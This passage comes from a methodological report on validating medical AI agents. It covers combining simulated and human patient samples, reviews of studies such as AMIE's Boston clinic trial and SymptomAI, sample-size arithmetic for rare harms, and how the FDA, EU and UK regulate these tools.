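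Yanagita's averages also do not show whether the students who did best with GPT-4o did best with the physician, but the published statistics allow a rough estimate. They imply that the difference between a student's two scores had a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, compared with about 2.4 if the scores were unrelated. The correlation was therefore close to zero, roughly 0.1 at most. Although the two averages were only 1.2 points apart, neither test could replace the other for ranking these students. This does not prove that the simulated patient was at fault, because students at the same stage of training may differ too little for any two tests to rank them consistently.

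### Combining a large simulated sample with a small human one

A validator who can afford only a small number of human conversations can use them to correct a large simulated sample. The method requires pairs: the agent handles the same case once with a person and once with a simulated patient. The corrected score is

simulated mean + average of (human result − simulated result) over the paired cases

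Suppose the invented agent's 82% score in simulation comes from 2,000 cases. The validator draws another 100 cases at random from the same source and runs each one with both a simulated patient and a person. On these cases, the agent scores 80% in simulation and 66% with people. The corrected score is 82 + (66 − 80), or 68%.

The human conversations alone would have given 66%. The simulation adds one piece of information, which is that the 100 paired cases were slightly harder than usual, at least with simulated patients. The human score on them is therefore probably a little low. How much to raise it depends on how well simulated results track human ones, so a better version of the method includes a weight, w:

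corrected score = H + w × (S_all − S_paired)

H is the human score on the paired cases, S_paired is the simulated score on the same cases, and S_all is the simulated score on the large sample. In the example, the estimate is 66 + w × (82 − 80). It equals the simple correction when w is 1 and the human score alone when w is 0.

Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. Its main advantage, as *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) explains, is that it relies on the human sample alone if the predictions turn out to be useless.

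### How many people the simulation can replace

The gain depends on the correlation, ρ, between the human and simulated results for the same case. Let σ_H and σ_S be the standard deviations of the individual human and simulated results, and let n be the number of pairs. If the simulated sample is so large that S_all has almost no random error, the variance of the corrected score is

(σ_H² − 2wρσ_Hσ_S + w²σ_S²) / n

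This is smallest when w = ρσ_H / σ_S. Substituting that weight leaves

(1 − ρ²) × σ_H² / n

The human sample alone has a variance of σ_H² / n, and the best weight reduces this by a fraction ρ², the squared correlation. The last column of the table shows the effect of a weight of 1, assuming human and simulated results have the same variance.

| Correlation | Variance saved with the best weight | What 100 people are worth | Variance with a weight of 1, compared with people alone |
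|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 people | 200% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 110 people | 140% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 133 people | 100% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 526 people | 20% |

A weak correlation improves precision very little. In the example, 100 people alone give a 95% margin of error of 9.3 points. A correlation of 0.3 narrows it to 8.9 points, and a correlation of 0.9 narrows it to 4.0. When the correlation is below 0.5, the simple correction makes the estimate less precise than ignoring the simulation.

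These reductions in variance assume an almost unlimited number of simulated cases. With 2,000 simulated cases and 100 pairs, a correlation of 0.9 reduces the variance by 77% instead of 81%. With only 100 simulated cases besides the pairs, it reduces the variance by about 40%.

Even an excellent simulation may not correlate highly with individual results, because each person's result is partly luck. Suppose the agent's true success rate with people averages 50% and varies between cases with a standard deviation of 20 points. A simulation that predicted every case's rate perfectly would still have a correlation of only 0.4 with individual results, and would save 16%. To do better, it would have to predict which people will succeed on the same case. That might be possible if the validator gave each simulated patient the health literacy and habits of the person it was paired with, but the Oxford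 simulated patients were not given this information.

### Why a slope is not a correlation

It is tempting to read the Oxford slopes of 0.20 to 0.33 as correlations and square them. However, a slope also depends on how widely the two sets of scores vary:

slope = correlation × (spread of human scores / spread of simulated scores)

A slope of 0.33 means a correlation of 0.33 if the simulated and human scenario scores have the same spread, but 0.74 if their standard deviations are 45 and 20 points, respectively. The Oxford simulated scores were nearly all 0% or 100%, so they were probably much more spread out than the volunteers' averages. If the published margins of error are ordinary 95% intervals, the correlation between scenario averages for GPT-4o was about 0.7, but with only ten scenarios, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

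A correlation of 0.7 between averages of about 60 responses would not have halved the number of volunteers needed, because averages are much easier to predict than individual responses. On the question about level of care, a volunteer's answer is either right or wrong, so the human results have a standard deviation of about 50 points. GPT-4o's simulated scores, which lie between 0% and 100%, cannot have a larger one, so their correlation with individual responses could not have been much above 0.33. The simulation would therefore have reduced the variance by at most about 11%. For conditions, where the slopes were close to zero, the estimated reduction would be negligible.

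The slope is useful in the combined estimate because the best weight, ρσ_H / σ_S, is the slope of the line that predicts human results from simulated ones. A validator using the Oxford data would give the simulated results for level of care a weight of about 0.3 and largely ignore the simulated results for conditions.

### Making the pairs count

The validator should choose the paired cases at random from the cases that the final score will cover. If people receive only the easy or safe ones, the correction may be wrong for the rest. Spreading people over many cases is usually better than having many people attempt a few, because ten cases are too few to estimate the correlation between simulated and human results well, however many people attempt them. With 100 different cases, an observed correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 0.8.

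The validator should also finalize the simulated patient's instructions before looking at the paired results. Adjusting the instructions until the simulated scores match the human ones would make the simulation look more accurate than it is.

A new version of the agent needs new pairs. For example, if an update teaches the agent to ask about a symptom that people often fail to mention, the old correction of −14 points could be far too large.

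The corrected score also applies only to the kind of people in the pairs, so pairing simulated patients with volunteers gives an estimate for volunteers, not for real patients. Real patients are harder to pair because they arrive without a case file. The validator would have to build each simulated patient afterwards from the person's records and eventual diagnosis.

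## Moving from patient actors to supervised real patients

Developers usually bring people into testing in stages, because real patients can reveal the most about an agent but could also be harmed by it.

| Who talks to the agent | What they add | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Patient actors | Human wording and human reactions | Facts of their own, and anything to fear |
| Volunteers | Untrained people deciding what to mention | Their own symptoms, and real consequences |
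| Real patients, with a clinician watching | Their own symptoms, worry and consequences | Patients whom the study excludes, and behaviour when nobody is watching |
| Real patients in a comparative trial | The agent's effect compared with an alternative | Rare harms, unless the trial is very large |

Each stage makes the test more realistic, but it can measure the simulation gap only if there is a simulated score for comparison. A validator should therefore check, for each study, whether the participants resemble the intended users and whether such a score exists.

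### Patient actors

Google has tested AMIE with patient actors in several studies modelled on the practical exams in which medical students see a series of acted cases. In the first, published in *Nature* in 2025, actors chatted by text with AMIE or a primary care doctor, and AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. As *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* acknowledges, doctors do not normally work by text alone, so the format probably put them at a disadvantage.

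*Nature* published a second AMIE study, on managing disease over several visits, in June 2026. In *堪比内科医生，科学家开发医疗AI模型管理患者*, the science journalist Feng (2026) reports that the study compared AMIE with 21 general practitioners on 100 scenarios from five specialties. AMIE matched the doctors' reasoning about management, chose treatments and tests more precisely, and followed clinical guidelines more closely. In both studies, people played the patients during the test. Google used simulated patients earlier, while developing the systems.

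On the same day, *Nature* published a study of MIRA, an agent from Heidelberg University Hospital that can order tests, prescribe drugs and arrange surgery. MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of cases correctly, against 78.1% for a panel of six doctors. The cases came from more than 500 real emergency visits, but a language model played the patients and gave answers that matched the clinical notes. MIRA could therefore probably get a fact as soon as it asked, even if the real patient had been slow to reveal it.

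Midhun Parakkal Unni, who works on AI for health at the University of Sheffield, considered the use of a language model to play the patient one of the main limitations of both papers. This criticism applies fully to MIRA's test but less to AMIE's, which used human actors. Parakkal Unni also suspected that MIRA's underlying model had been trained on papers based on the same hospital records, which could have raised MIRA's score. Both tests may also fail to capture how people behave when their lives are at risk, since neither a language model nor an actor is in danger.

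Actors can also test agents that see and hear. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), ten resident physicians played patients in 20 scenarios over live video. They performed each scenario four times, once with a primary care doctor and once with each of three AI agents, in random order and without knowing which agent was which. This design keeps the illness and the actor the same, so a difference in scores is more likely to come from the consultation. A second actor repeated half of the scenarios, which helps show how much scores depend on who plays the patient.

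By the fourth performance, an actor has already told the story three times. Resident physicians who play patients also know which details matter for a diagnosis, while a real patient may not know whether a stiff neck is worth mentioning.

Volunteers lack the rehearsal and training of patient actors, so they may leave out important facts, as the Oxford volunteers did. But they have no reason to be embarrassed by a scripted symptom, and they are not harmed if they follow bad advice.

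### AMIE in a Boston clinic

The first study of AMIE with patients in a clinic took place at Healthcare Associates, a primary care practice in Boston with about 40,000 patients. It ran from April to November 2025, and *The Lancet* published it in October 2026. Participants had booked urgent appointments for a new problem, and clinic staff had decided that none needed emergency care.

Up to five days before the appointment, each patient chatted with AMIE by text from a computer at home or elsewhere. AMIE took a history, summarised it for the patient to correct, and then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. A physician watched the patient's screen over a video call, with the camera off. The physician had to stop the chat if someone seemed at risk of harm, if AMIE was distressing the patient, if its advice could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop.

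After the chat, the same physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors. A different physician received the transcript and a summary before seeing the patient at the appointment.

The first 50 patients used a version of AMIE built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Replies then became too slow, so the team switched to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss of quality, but the overall results combine two versions of the agent.

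Patients had to be adults with a single main complaint, English as their primary language, an account on the clinic's website and a laptop or desktop computer. The team excluded pregnant patients because of restrictions from the hospital's ethics board. They also excluded patients with mental health complaints, because they had not validated AMIE for these even in simulation.

Accounts of the study report either 100 or 98 patients. Of the 114 who began a chat, 100 completed it. Of the other 14, seven had technical problems or departed from the protocol, five had system failures, and two turned out to meet an exclusion criterion. Two of the 100 then missed their appointments, one because the symptoms had gone and the other because she was outside Massachusetts and state law did not allow the video visit. The count of safety stops covers all 100 completed chats, while the diagnostic results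 cover the 98 patients who also saw a doctor.

The two people excluded late had each booked an appointment for one problem but wanted to discuss another, which involved pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other. Simulated patients rarely do this, because their developer must think to write a false reason for the visit into the case file.

### What the supervising physicians did

The physicians did not stop any chats. The preprint describes three occasions on which they spoke up:

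- One asked about further symptoms to rule out a possible emergency.
- One explained when the patient should seek emergency care.
- One corrected AMIE, which had said that a past operation was still to come.

Reports of the *Lancet* version give higher numbers. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* mentions one invented statement by AMIE and five chats in which someone added clinical information. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) says physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats. The two versions may count different things, but a cautious validator should use the higher figure.

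Up to about 6% of patients therefore received information or a correction that AMIE alone would not have given them. This figure is more informative for anyone considering unsupervised use than the absence of safety stops, because the number of stops depends on how serious a problem had to be before a physician intervened. A serious fault that occurs only occasionally could also have been missed in 100 chats.

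A doctor later rated one chat "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed cancer as a possibility and the patient became anxious. A test with actors could easily have missed this harm, since actors know the illness is fictional.

The study cannot show whether AMIE would send someone to hospital in time, because none of the patients needed emergency care. Patients also knew that a physician was watching, and the team thinks this probably discouraged them from challenging AMIE with things they had read online. Such challenges can make a model's advice less safe.

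Having a physician watch every chat is expensive, and other teams have used lighter supervision. At the health company Alan, a physician has to rate each reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes. The team testing the mental health chatbot Therabot monitored all its replies and contacted patients when a reply was inappropriate. These methods need less of a physician's attention during the chat, but the patient may act on a bad reply before anyone corrects it.

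### How accurate AMIE was

Eight weeks after each appointment, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's suggestions read the patient's records and agreed on a final diagnosis. AMIE had listed this diagnosis, or something very close to it, first for 55 of the 98 patients (56%). It was among the first three suggestions for 73 (about 75%) and among the first seven for 88 (90%). A list of seven gives an agent many chances to be right, and it gives the patient more to worry about.

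The final diagnosis was not fully independent of AMIE. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test had confirmed it, so it rested on a doctor's judgement, and the clinic doctor had usually received AMIE's list beforehand. If AMIE persuaded the doctor of a wrong diagnosis, the study could have counted AMIE as right. AMIE tended to be more accurate in these 52 cases than in the 46 that a test had confirmed, but the difference was not significant, and illnesses that need a test may be harder to diagnose from a conversation.

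Physicians also compared AMIE's diagnoses and management plans with those of the clinic's doctors, without knowing whose were whose. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the plans were, but they rated the clinic doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. AMIE could not examine the patients or read their records, which may explain why it suggested broader and less economical investigations.

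The comparison does not show how the doctors would have done alone, because they had AMIE's transcript as well as their own findings. The team kept AMIE's management plans from both patients and doctors, so no one followed them, and the safety rating of those plans is an opinion about what was written.

The physicians could also sometimes tell whose work they were reading. They guessed in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were correct (59% of all cases).

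### How real patients differed from actors

Physicians rated AMIE's conversations higher than in the earlier actor studies, but patients rated them lower. The difference was clearest on trust. Fewer than half of the patients thought AMIE would keep their information confidential, or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. The team suggests that acted consultations may be a poor guide to patients' experience. This is plausible because an actor has no private information at stake.

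The difference between the two sets of ratings does not measure the simulation gap, because the clinic study also used a newer model, a different task and different illnesses.

The comparison also covers ratings, not what the patients wrote. The supervising physicians did notice that older patients often needed more time because they typed slowly, took many medicines or had complicated histories. A simulated patient with the same history answers in seconds, so a test that counts only turns would not measure the extra effort.

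AMIE's internal record of each conversation also showed that its confidence increased as the conversation went on, but greater confidence did not mean a more accurate diagnosis. Further questions improved its list of diagnoses only when it was already on the right track. A developer therefore could not safely use AMIE's confidence to decide which chats a physician should check.

Google announced the *Lancet* publication in Schaekermann's (2026) article *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. The title suggests more than the study could test, because every patient used AMIE, with no comparison group. An earlier article, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam's *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (2026), states that the study cannot measure AMIE's benefit over the clinic's usual practice.

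Doctors who had read the transcript found it helpful for 33 of 44 visits, and thought it might have changed what they did in 57%. But doctors returned only 61% of the questionnaires, and those who liked AMIE may have been more willing to reply.

According to Hits Radio, the researchers say the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the UK's Royal College of GPs, made a similar point and called for larger, independent studies that compare such tools with current care.

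### SymptomAI and its missing diagnoses

SymptomAI reached far more people than AMIE, through an app instead of in a clinic. The study ran from June 2025 to April 2026. Breda and colleagues found that the four versions that interviewed Fitbit users were more accurate than the fifth, which let the user lead. Two of the four followed the standard questions that doctors learn to ask, and two chose their own.

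Agents that chose their own questions included the right diagnosis among their first five suggestions 72.1% of the time, compared with 77.5% for agents that used standard questions. The difference could be due to chance.

The team relied on participants to report any diagnosis from a health professional, both at the start and two weeks later, and treated it as the correct answer. Only 1,228 of the 13,917 participants (9%) reported one. For 517 of them, two clinicians read the conversation and each listed the likely diagnoses. Another clinician then compared their lists with SymptomAI's without knowing which was which.

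This clinician ranked SymptomAI's list first in more than half of the cases, compared with the one-third expected by chance. SymptomAI's list was also more likely to contain the reported diagnosis. Only SymptomAI was right in about 2.6 times as many cases as only the clinician was.

The result is good evidence that SymptomAI can interpret a conversation, but it does not show that SymptomAI interviews patients better than a doctor would. The clinicians could only use the answers to the agent's questions, and could not ask about anything it had missed.

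The reported diagnoses could also be wrong if participants misremembered what a doctor told them or if the doctor was mistaken. Participants who were diagnosed before the chat might have described their symptoms with the diagnosis in mind, which would make the agent's task easier.

The other 91% of participants are a bigger problem because nobody knows how accurate SymptomAI was for them. The team found that people who reported a diagnosis were similar to the whole group in age, gender and weight, and had a fairly similar mix of illnesses. But for people without a reported diagnosis, the team had to use SymptomAI's own diagnosis, so this comparison would not reveal whether it had mistaken an unusual illness for a common one. People whose symptoms cleared up, or whom SymptomAI wrongly reassured, may also have been less likely to see a doctor and get a diagnosis to report.

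Fitbit users who want to understand their symptoms are close to the intended users of a health app. To see whether the results would hold beyond this group, the team also collected symptoms and diagnoses from 1,509 members of a general US survey panel. An automated grader found the right diagnosis in SymptomAI's first five suggestions for 72.6% of the panel, compared with 77.7% of the Fitbit users. The small drop is reassuring because the two groups had quite different illnesses.

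The study's five versions would make a useful test for simulated patients, although the study itself measured performance and not the simulation gap. A developer could run the same five versions with simulated patients to see whether the user-led version again came last. If the simulated patients volunteered everything in their case files, that version might do as well as the others, and the developer would learn not to rely on the simulation when choosing between interviewing styles.

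### Trials with a comparison group

A comparative trial can show whether an agent changes anything for patients, but the result depends on what the comparison group receives. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, tested an agent that helps people prepare for a medical appointment. It asks about their situation, explains what to expect and suggests questions for the doctor. The comparison group used a chatbot built on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with only brief instructions.

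The trial took place in the Google Health app, and the results include conversations from 802 adults. The table shows the share of conversations rated positively. Participants gave the ratings in the first three rows, and clinicians who did not know the study's design gave those in the last.

| Rating | Plain chatbot | Preparation agent |
|---|---|---|
| Felt prepared for the visit | 57.0% | 73.8% |
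| Felt confident about what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Was satisfied with the tool | 62.0% | 74.0% |
| Every step of the preparation was comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |

The clinicians rated the two chatbots as similarly safe. Their ratings did not correlate significantly with the participants' ratings of the same conversations, so a developer cannot use one as a substitute for the other. Likewise, a language model that imitates clinicians' ratings may be of little use for judging whether patients felt prepared.

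The participants wanted to prepare for a medical visit, so they resemble the intended users in that respect. But everyone in the trial prepared with a chatbot, so it compares two ways of using AI rather than AI with ordinary care. The team also asked about the visit two weeks later, but got answers for only 95 conversations, 22 of them with the plain chatbot. Like AMIE's clinic study, the trial had no score from simulated patients to compare with its results.

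Dropout and exclusions could have affected the comparison. After randomly assigning participants, Tan and colleagues excluded conversations that were empty, were not about health or had started from the wrong part of the app. Among people who started using their chatbot, the analysis included 50% of those with the preparation agent and 42% of those with the plain one. The two groups may therefore have differed in more than the chatbot they used, for example if less motivated people gave up sooner on one of them. The result could still be correct, but random assignment gives less assurance that the groups were comparable.

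*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* cites another randomised trial, by Tao and colleagues in 2026, in which a chatbot took patients' histories before they saw a specialist. The chatbot made consultations more efficient and improved patients' impression of how well their care was coordinated. A randomised trial of Therabot was published in 2025, though Therabot treats mental health problems rather than diagnosing them.

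Choosing what to measure involves a trade-off. As *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains, some outcomes are easy to attribute to the AI but matter less to patients, while outcomes such as death matter a great deal but have many other causes. For an agent that takes histories before a visit, a reasonable compromise might be to measure whether the doctor reaches the right diagnosis sooner, or whether the patient has to come back.

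The primer also describes trials that randomly assign whole clinics or individual doctors instead of patients. This makes sense when a doctor who has seen AMIE's questions might start asking them of patients in the comparison group too. Such trials usually need more patients, because those who share a doctor or clinic tend to have similar results.

### Who ends up in the results

A study with real patients still describes only those who were eligible, agreed to take part and stayed to the end.

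| Study | Starting group | Began using the agent | Contributed to the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE in Boston | 1,452 urgent visits | 114 | 98 |
| SymptomAI | Fitbit users | 13,917 | 1,228 with a reported diagnosis |
| Visit preparation | 5,960 people assigned at random | 1,656 | 802 |

In Boston, patients over 60 made more than half of all urgent visits, but 51% of the study's participants were under 50. Participants needed a computer so that a physician could watch the screen, and this requirement probably kept out some older and poorer patients. Just over half of the participants said they were extremely confident about filling in medical forms. An agent that depends on clear typed answers would probably do better with this group than with the clinic's patients as a whole.

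Where the study includes enough people from each group, a validator can adjust for such differences. Suppose an agent's first suggestion is right for 60% of younger patients and 45% of older ones, and that 30% of the participants are older. These numbers are invented. The study would report

0.70 × 60 + 0.30 × 45 = 55.5%

If 55% of the clinic's patients are older, the expected figure for the clinic is

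0.45 × 60 + 0.55 × 45 = 51.8%

The adjustment assumes that the older people who took part resemble those who did not. That is doubtful if the study accepted only people comfortable with a computer.

Adjustment cannot account for people whom a study leaves out entirely. AMIE's clinic study and the visit preparation trial both excluded pregnancy and mental health problems, and the trial also excluded sexually transmitted infections. These are common reasons to consult a chatbot in private, and patients may be especially reluctant to disclose them. Developers can simulate such patients without putting anyone at risk, but they have no results from real patients to check the simulation against.

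### Measuring the gap in a clinic

A team that has run a study like the one in Boston already has the records and final diagnoses it needs to build a simulated version of each real patient. The case files should leave out anything the patient could not have known, such as the result of a later scan. The transcript alone would be a poor source, because it contains only what the patient volunteered or the agent asked about. The team would then run the same version of the agent with these simulated patients and grade its diagnoses by the same rules.

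In Boston, AMIE's first suggested diagnosis was right for 56% of patients, with a margin of error of about ten points. A score of 75% on simulated patients would therefore be clearly too high, but 60% would be compatible with no gap between simulated and real patients. Finding the cause of a gap takes less data than measuring it precisely. If a reader labelled which key symptoms each real and simulated patient volunteered, even 98 pairs of transcripts could reveal a large difference in disclosure.

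## Deciding what evidence is enough to deploy

How much evidence an agent needs depends on what people will use it for. An agent that prepares patients for an appointment can make mistakes that a doctor will correct within days. The same mistakes could be fatal in an agent that tells people at night whether to call an ambulance. The developer should first write down who will use the agent, for which problems, what it will tell them and who, if anyone, will check its advice.

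### What testing with people must establish

For an agent that advises patients directly, tests with people need to show five things:

1. **Patients disclose what the agent needs.** A clinician can interview the same patients afterwards and note any important fact that the agent never learned.
2. **The advice is correct and patients understand it.** Patients can explain in their own words what they have been told to do, and how soon.
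3. **Patients act on the advice safely.** This takes follow-up, because a transcript ends before the patient does anything.
4. **Serious errors are rarer than an agreed limit.** Clinicians and patients should help set the limit, since the developer has an interest in a loose one.
5. **The results hold in each group the agent will serve.** A good average can hide a group that gets poor advice.

The developer should set the pass marks before testing starts, including one for the whole process, because many patients can be lost overall even when each step has a high success rate. If 90% of patients disclose enough, the agent advises 90% of those correctly, 90% of those understand the advice, and 90% of those follow it, only 66% of patients (0.9⁴) get through all four steps.

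### The arithmetic of rare harm

If an agent makes a serious error with a share r of patients, the chance of seeing no errors in n patients is (1 − r)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large

| Patients, with no serious errors seen | Error rates the test rules out |
|---|---|
| 10 | Above 26% |
| 98 | Above 3% |
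| 300 | Above 1% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

The main results of AMIE's clinic study covered 98 patients. Even if none of them had been affected by a serious error, the true rate could still have been as high as one patient in 33. With no errors in a subgroup of ten patients, the rate could be as high as one in four.

Ruling out a serious error rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 patients if the agent makes no serious errors, about 4,700 if it makes one, and about 6,300 if it makes two. An agent with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 patients without a serious error. The developer should therefore plan a study larger than the minimum, or expect to pass only if the agent is much safer than the limit.

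A developer can sometimes run a smaller study by including only patients with whom the error is possible. Suppose 2% of users have an emergency and the developer worries that the agent will miss it. A study of 3,000 users would include about 60 emergencies. Testing the agent on 60 emergency patients, while hospital staff care for them and ignore its advice, would give roughly the same information about missed emergencies. However, people already in hospital may describe their symptoms differently from people deciding at home whether to go.

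Simulated patients do not count towards n, because the calculation assumes a random sample of the people the agent will serve. The combined human and simulated estimate does not help much either. If no person in the paired sample experienced a serious error, the pairs cannot show whether simulated errors predict real ones.

### Why "no safety stops" is not "no harm"

The calculation also assumes that someone notices every error. If observers notice only a share d of errors, the limit becomes about 3/(n × d). With 98 patients and observers who notice 60% of serious errors, the limit rises from 3% to 5%.

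Even with no safety stops, AMIE may therefore have caused harm that the supervising physicians missed or thought too minor to interrupt for. A supervisor can also prevent harm by correcting the agent, so a supervised study should count errors that would have caused harm if nobody had stepped in. Some harm happens later, for example, when a patient feels reassured and cancels an appointment.

Having two clinicians read the transcripts separately gives a rough estimate of d. Suppose one finds 12 serious errors, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second clinician caught two thirds of the first one's 12. If that clinician catches two thirds of all serious errors, the 10 they found imply a total of about 15, of which the pair found 14. The true total is probably higher, because an error that is hard for one clinician to spot is usually hard for the other too.

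### Choosing a comparator and a margin

Some errors are unavoidable, so the developer also needs to know how the agent compares with the alternative. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised this problem in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that possible comparators include an agreed correct answer, a panel of clinicians, and clinicians in ordinary practice. The FDA also asks whether to compare a device with what patients would get without it, which might be a delayed specialist review or no care.

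The most informative comparator is usually what the intended users would do without the agent, as in the Oxford study's control group. For an app that people consult at night, that might be calling a telephone advice line or using a search engine. If the alternative is very poor, an agent could beat it and still be dangerous, so the limit on serious errors should apply regardless. If a doctor will review the agent's advice, the test should compare the doctor's performance with and without the agent.

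The margin is how much worse than the comparator the agent may be and still pass. It largely determines the size of the trial. If the agent and the comparator each choose the right urgency for a share p of patients, the number needed in each group is about

2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / margin²

This gives the trial an 80% chance of success under the usual 2.5% limit on the chance of wrongly passing an agent that is worse by the full margin. With p at 80%, a margin of five percentage points requires about 1,000 patients per group. A margin of ten points requires only about 250, which makes the wider margin very tempting.

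A margin that looks small can still be unacceptable. If a telephone service underestimates the urgency of 4% of calls, a five-point margin would pass an agent that underestimates 9%, misdirecting 500 more people in every 10,000. Margins are better based on the number of extra people who could come to harm, and set separately for underestimates and overestimates of urgency. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the FDA is considering both kinds of error, since unnecessary referrals cause anxiety and use up resources.

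### What regulators ask for

The FDA has not yet set specific requirements for generative AI. It says its paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices is a basis for discussion and does not indicate what evidence the agency will expect. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the new paper drew more than 500 comments, and their advice differed widely.

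Under the FDA's proposal, risk depends on how far a product directs or takes action and how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be. The most detailed account is Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), though Innolitics is a consultancy that sells help with FDA submissions. According to Innolitics, advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high even though it is only information, and adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower the risk.

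The first of two testing stages would be benchmarking, which means large-scale testing without real patients. Many of the proposed benchmarks cover faults that simulated patients are good at exposing, such as giving in to a patient's reassurance, settling on a diagnosis too early or answering differently when someone rephrases a question. Those who judge the results, whether people or language models, should be independent of both the device's developer and the maker of the underlying model.

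After benchmarking comes clinical confirmation, for which the FDA suggests five methods:

- running the device on past patients' data
- running it on current cases without letting its output affect care
- having it interview patient actors
- having clinicians judge its work on real cases
- a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial

The FDA would not require a prospective study of every device. For a dialogue agent, however, past data are a weak substitute for such a study, because a recorded consultation cannot show how the patient would have answered the agent's own questions.

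Wilson Sonsini says the FDA accepts that simulations and "virtual patient avatars" could support standardised testing, but has asked the industry how developers should account for differences between synthetic and real data. Sample sizes are also undecided. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, expects these to be the hard part, and notes that the FDA's paper does not explain how developers should set their acceptance criteria.

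Existing decisions give little guidance. A US health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. Yet the maker of UpDoc, a diabetes app cleared in December 2025, calls it the first cleared medical software with patient-facing language models. These accounts may differ because of the model's role in UpDoc. Steptoe explains that the model handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose from a plan the patient's doctor sets.

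The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc marks clinical studies "not applicable" and never mentions a language model. The company had to show that its product was substantially equivalent to an existing insulin system and that representative patients and clinicians could carry out the critical tasks safely. This evidence may be reasonable when software with fixed rules makes the decision, but it would be poor evidence for an agent whose language model decides how urgent a symptom is.

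European Union law already requires clinical evidence for medical devices. Under the 2017 Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs assessment by an independent body, and devices in the highest-risk class usually need a clinical investigation. The regulation defines clinical data as information from the use of a device, and a clinical investigation as one involving human subjects. Conversations with a language model therefore do not seem to count as clinical data, though they could support claims about technical performance. The EU's AI Act also requires testing against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, but it lets the developer set the thresholds. The European Commission proposed changes to both laws in late 2025, so developers should check which version applies.

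In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency applies its general device rules to language models. It said in 2023 that a model developed or adapted for a medical purpose would probably be a medical device, while a general-purpose model sold without medical claims probably would not. Its AI Airlock programme lets developers work through regulatory problems under supervision.

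None of the three regulators appears to have said how much weight simulated evidence can carry. A developer who plans to rely on it should ask the regulator about this before running the tests.

### Products outside the device rules

In all three places, whether a product is a medical device depends largely on its intended purpose. Administrative tools and general wellness products usually fall outside the US rules. Some software for clinicians does too, if it meets four criteria that the CITI Program sets out. Broadly, it must not analyse images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, must support the clinician's decision without directing it, and must let the clinician see the reasons for its suggestions. Similar tools for patients and caregivers are generally devices.

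The regulatory status of consumer health chatbots is disputed. Epstein Becker Green reports that OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 and Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare four days later. Both let people connect their medical records. MedTech Dive says commercial chatbots are currently outside the FDA's remit, but the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* argues that health chatbots are legally medical devices, despite marketing that says otherwise.

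Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, took a more practical view of products that simply provide information, like ChatGPT or Google. "We're not going to outrun that lion," he said, according to MeriTalk. He wanted the agency to guard against major safety concerns rather than act on single inaccurate answers.

A patient with chest pain faces the same danger whether or not a product is exempt. A validator can't infer from an exemption whether an agent is safe, and a hospital or insurer that offers an exempt chatbot can still ask for the evidence described above.

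### Reporting guidelines

Reporting guidelines tell researchers what to publish, so that others can judge a study. They do not set pass marks.

DECIDE-AI (2022) covers early, small-scale evaluation of AI decision support with real patients. Researchers who follow it should report errors and malfunctions, how people used the system, and any changes to it during the study. They should therefore report a switch of models halfway through a clinic study, as happened in AMIE's.

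CONSORT-AI (2020) adds AI-specific items to the standard guideline for reporting randomised trials. They include the version of the system, how it handled poor or missing input, how people interacted with it, and an analysis of its errors. For a dialogue agent, a patient's vague or incomplete answer is a form of poor input.

CHART, a 2025 reporting guideline, covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. Under its 12 main items, researchers should report details such as the exact model, the instructions given to it, how they questioned it and how they judged its answers.

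These guidelines predate much of the work on simulated patients. A study that uses simulated patients should also publish the case files, personas, disclosure rules and model behind them, along with any comparison with people. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the simulated patients were unusually forthcoming.

### The dispute over pace

Those who want human trials before deployment can point to the Oxford study, where tests with simulated patients overestimated how well volunteers would do. Patients also have difficulty recognising wrong advice, so a harmful product might be in use for a long time before anyone complained.

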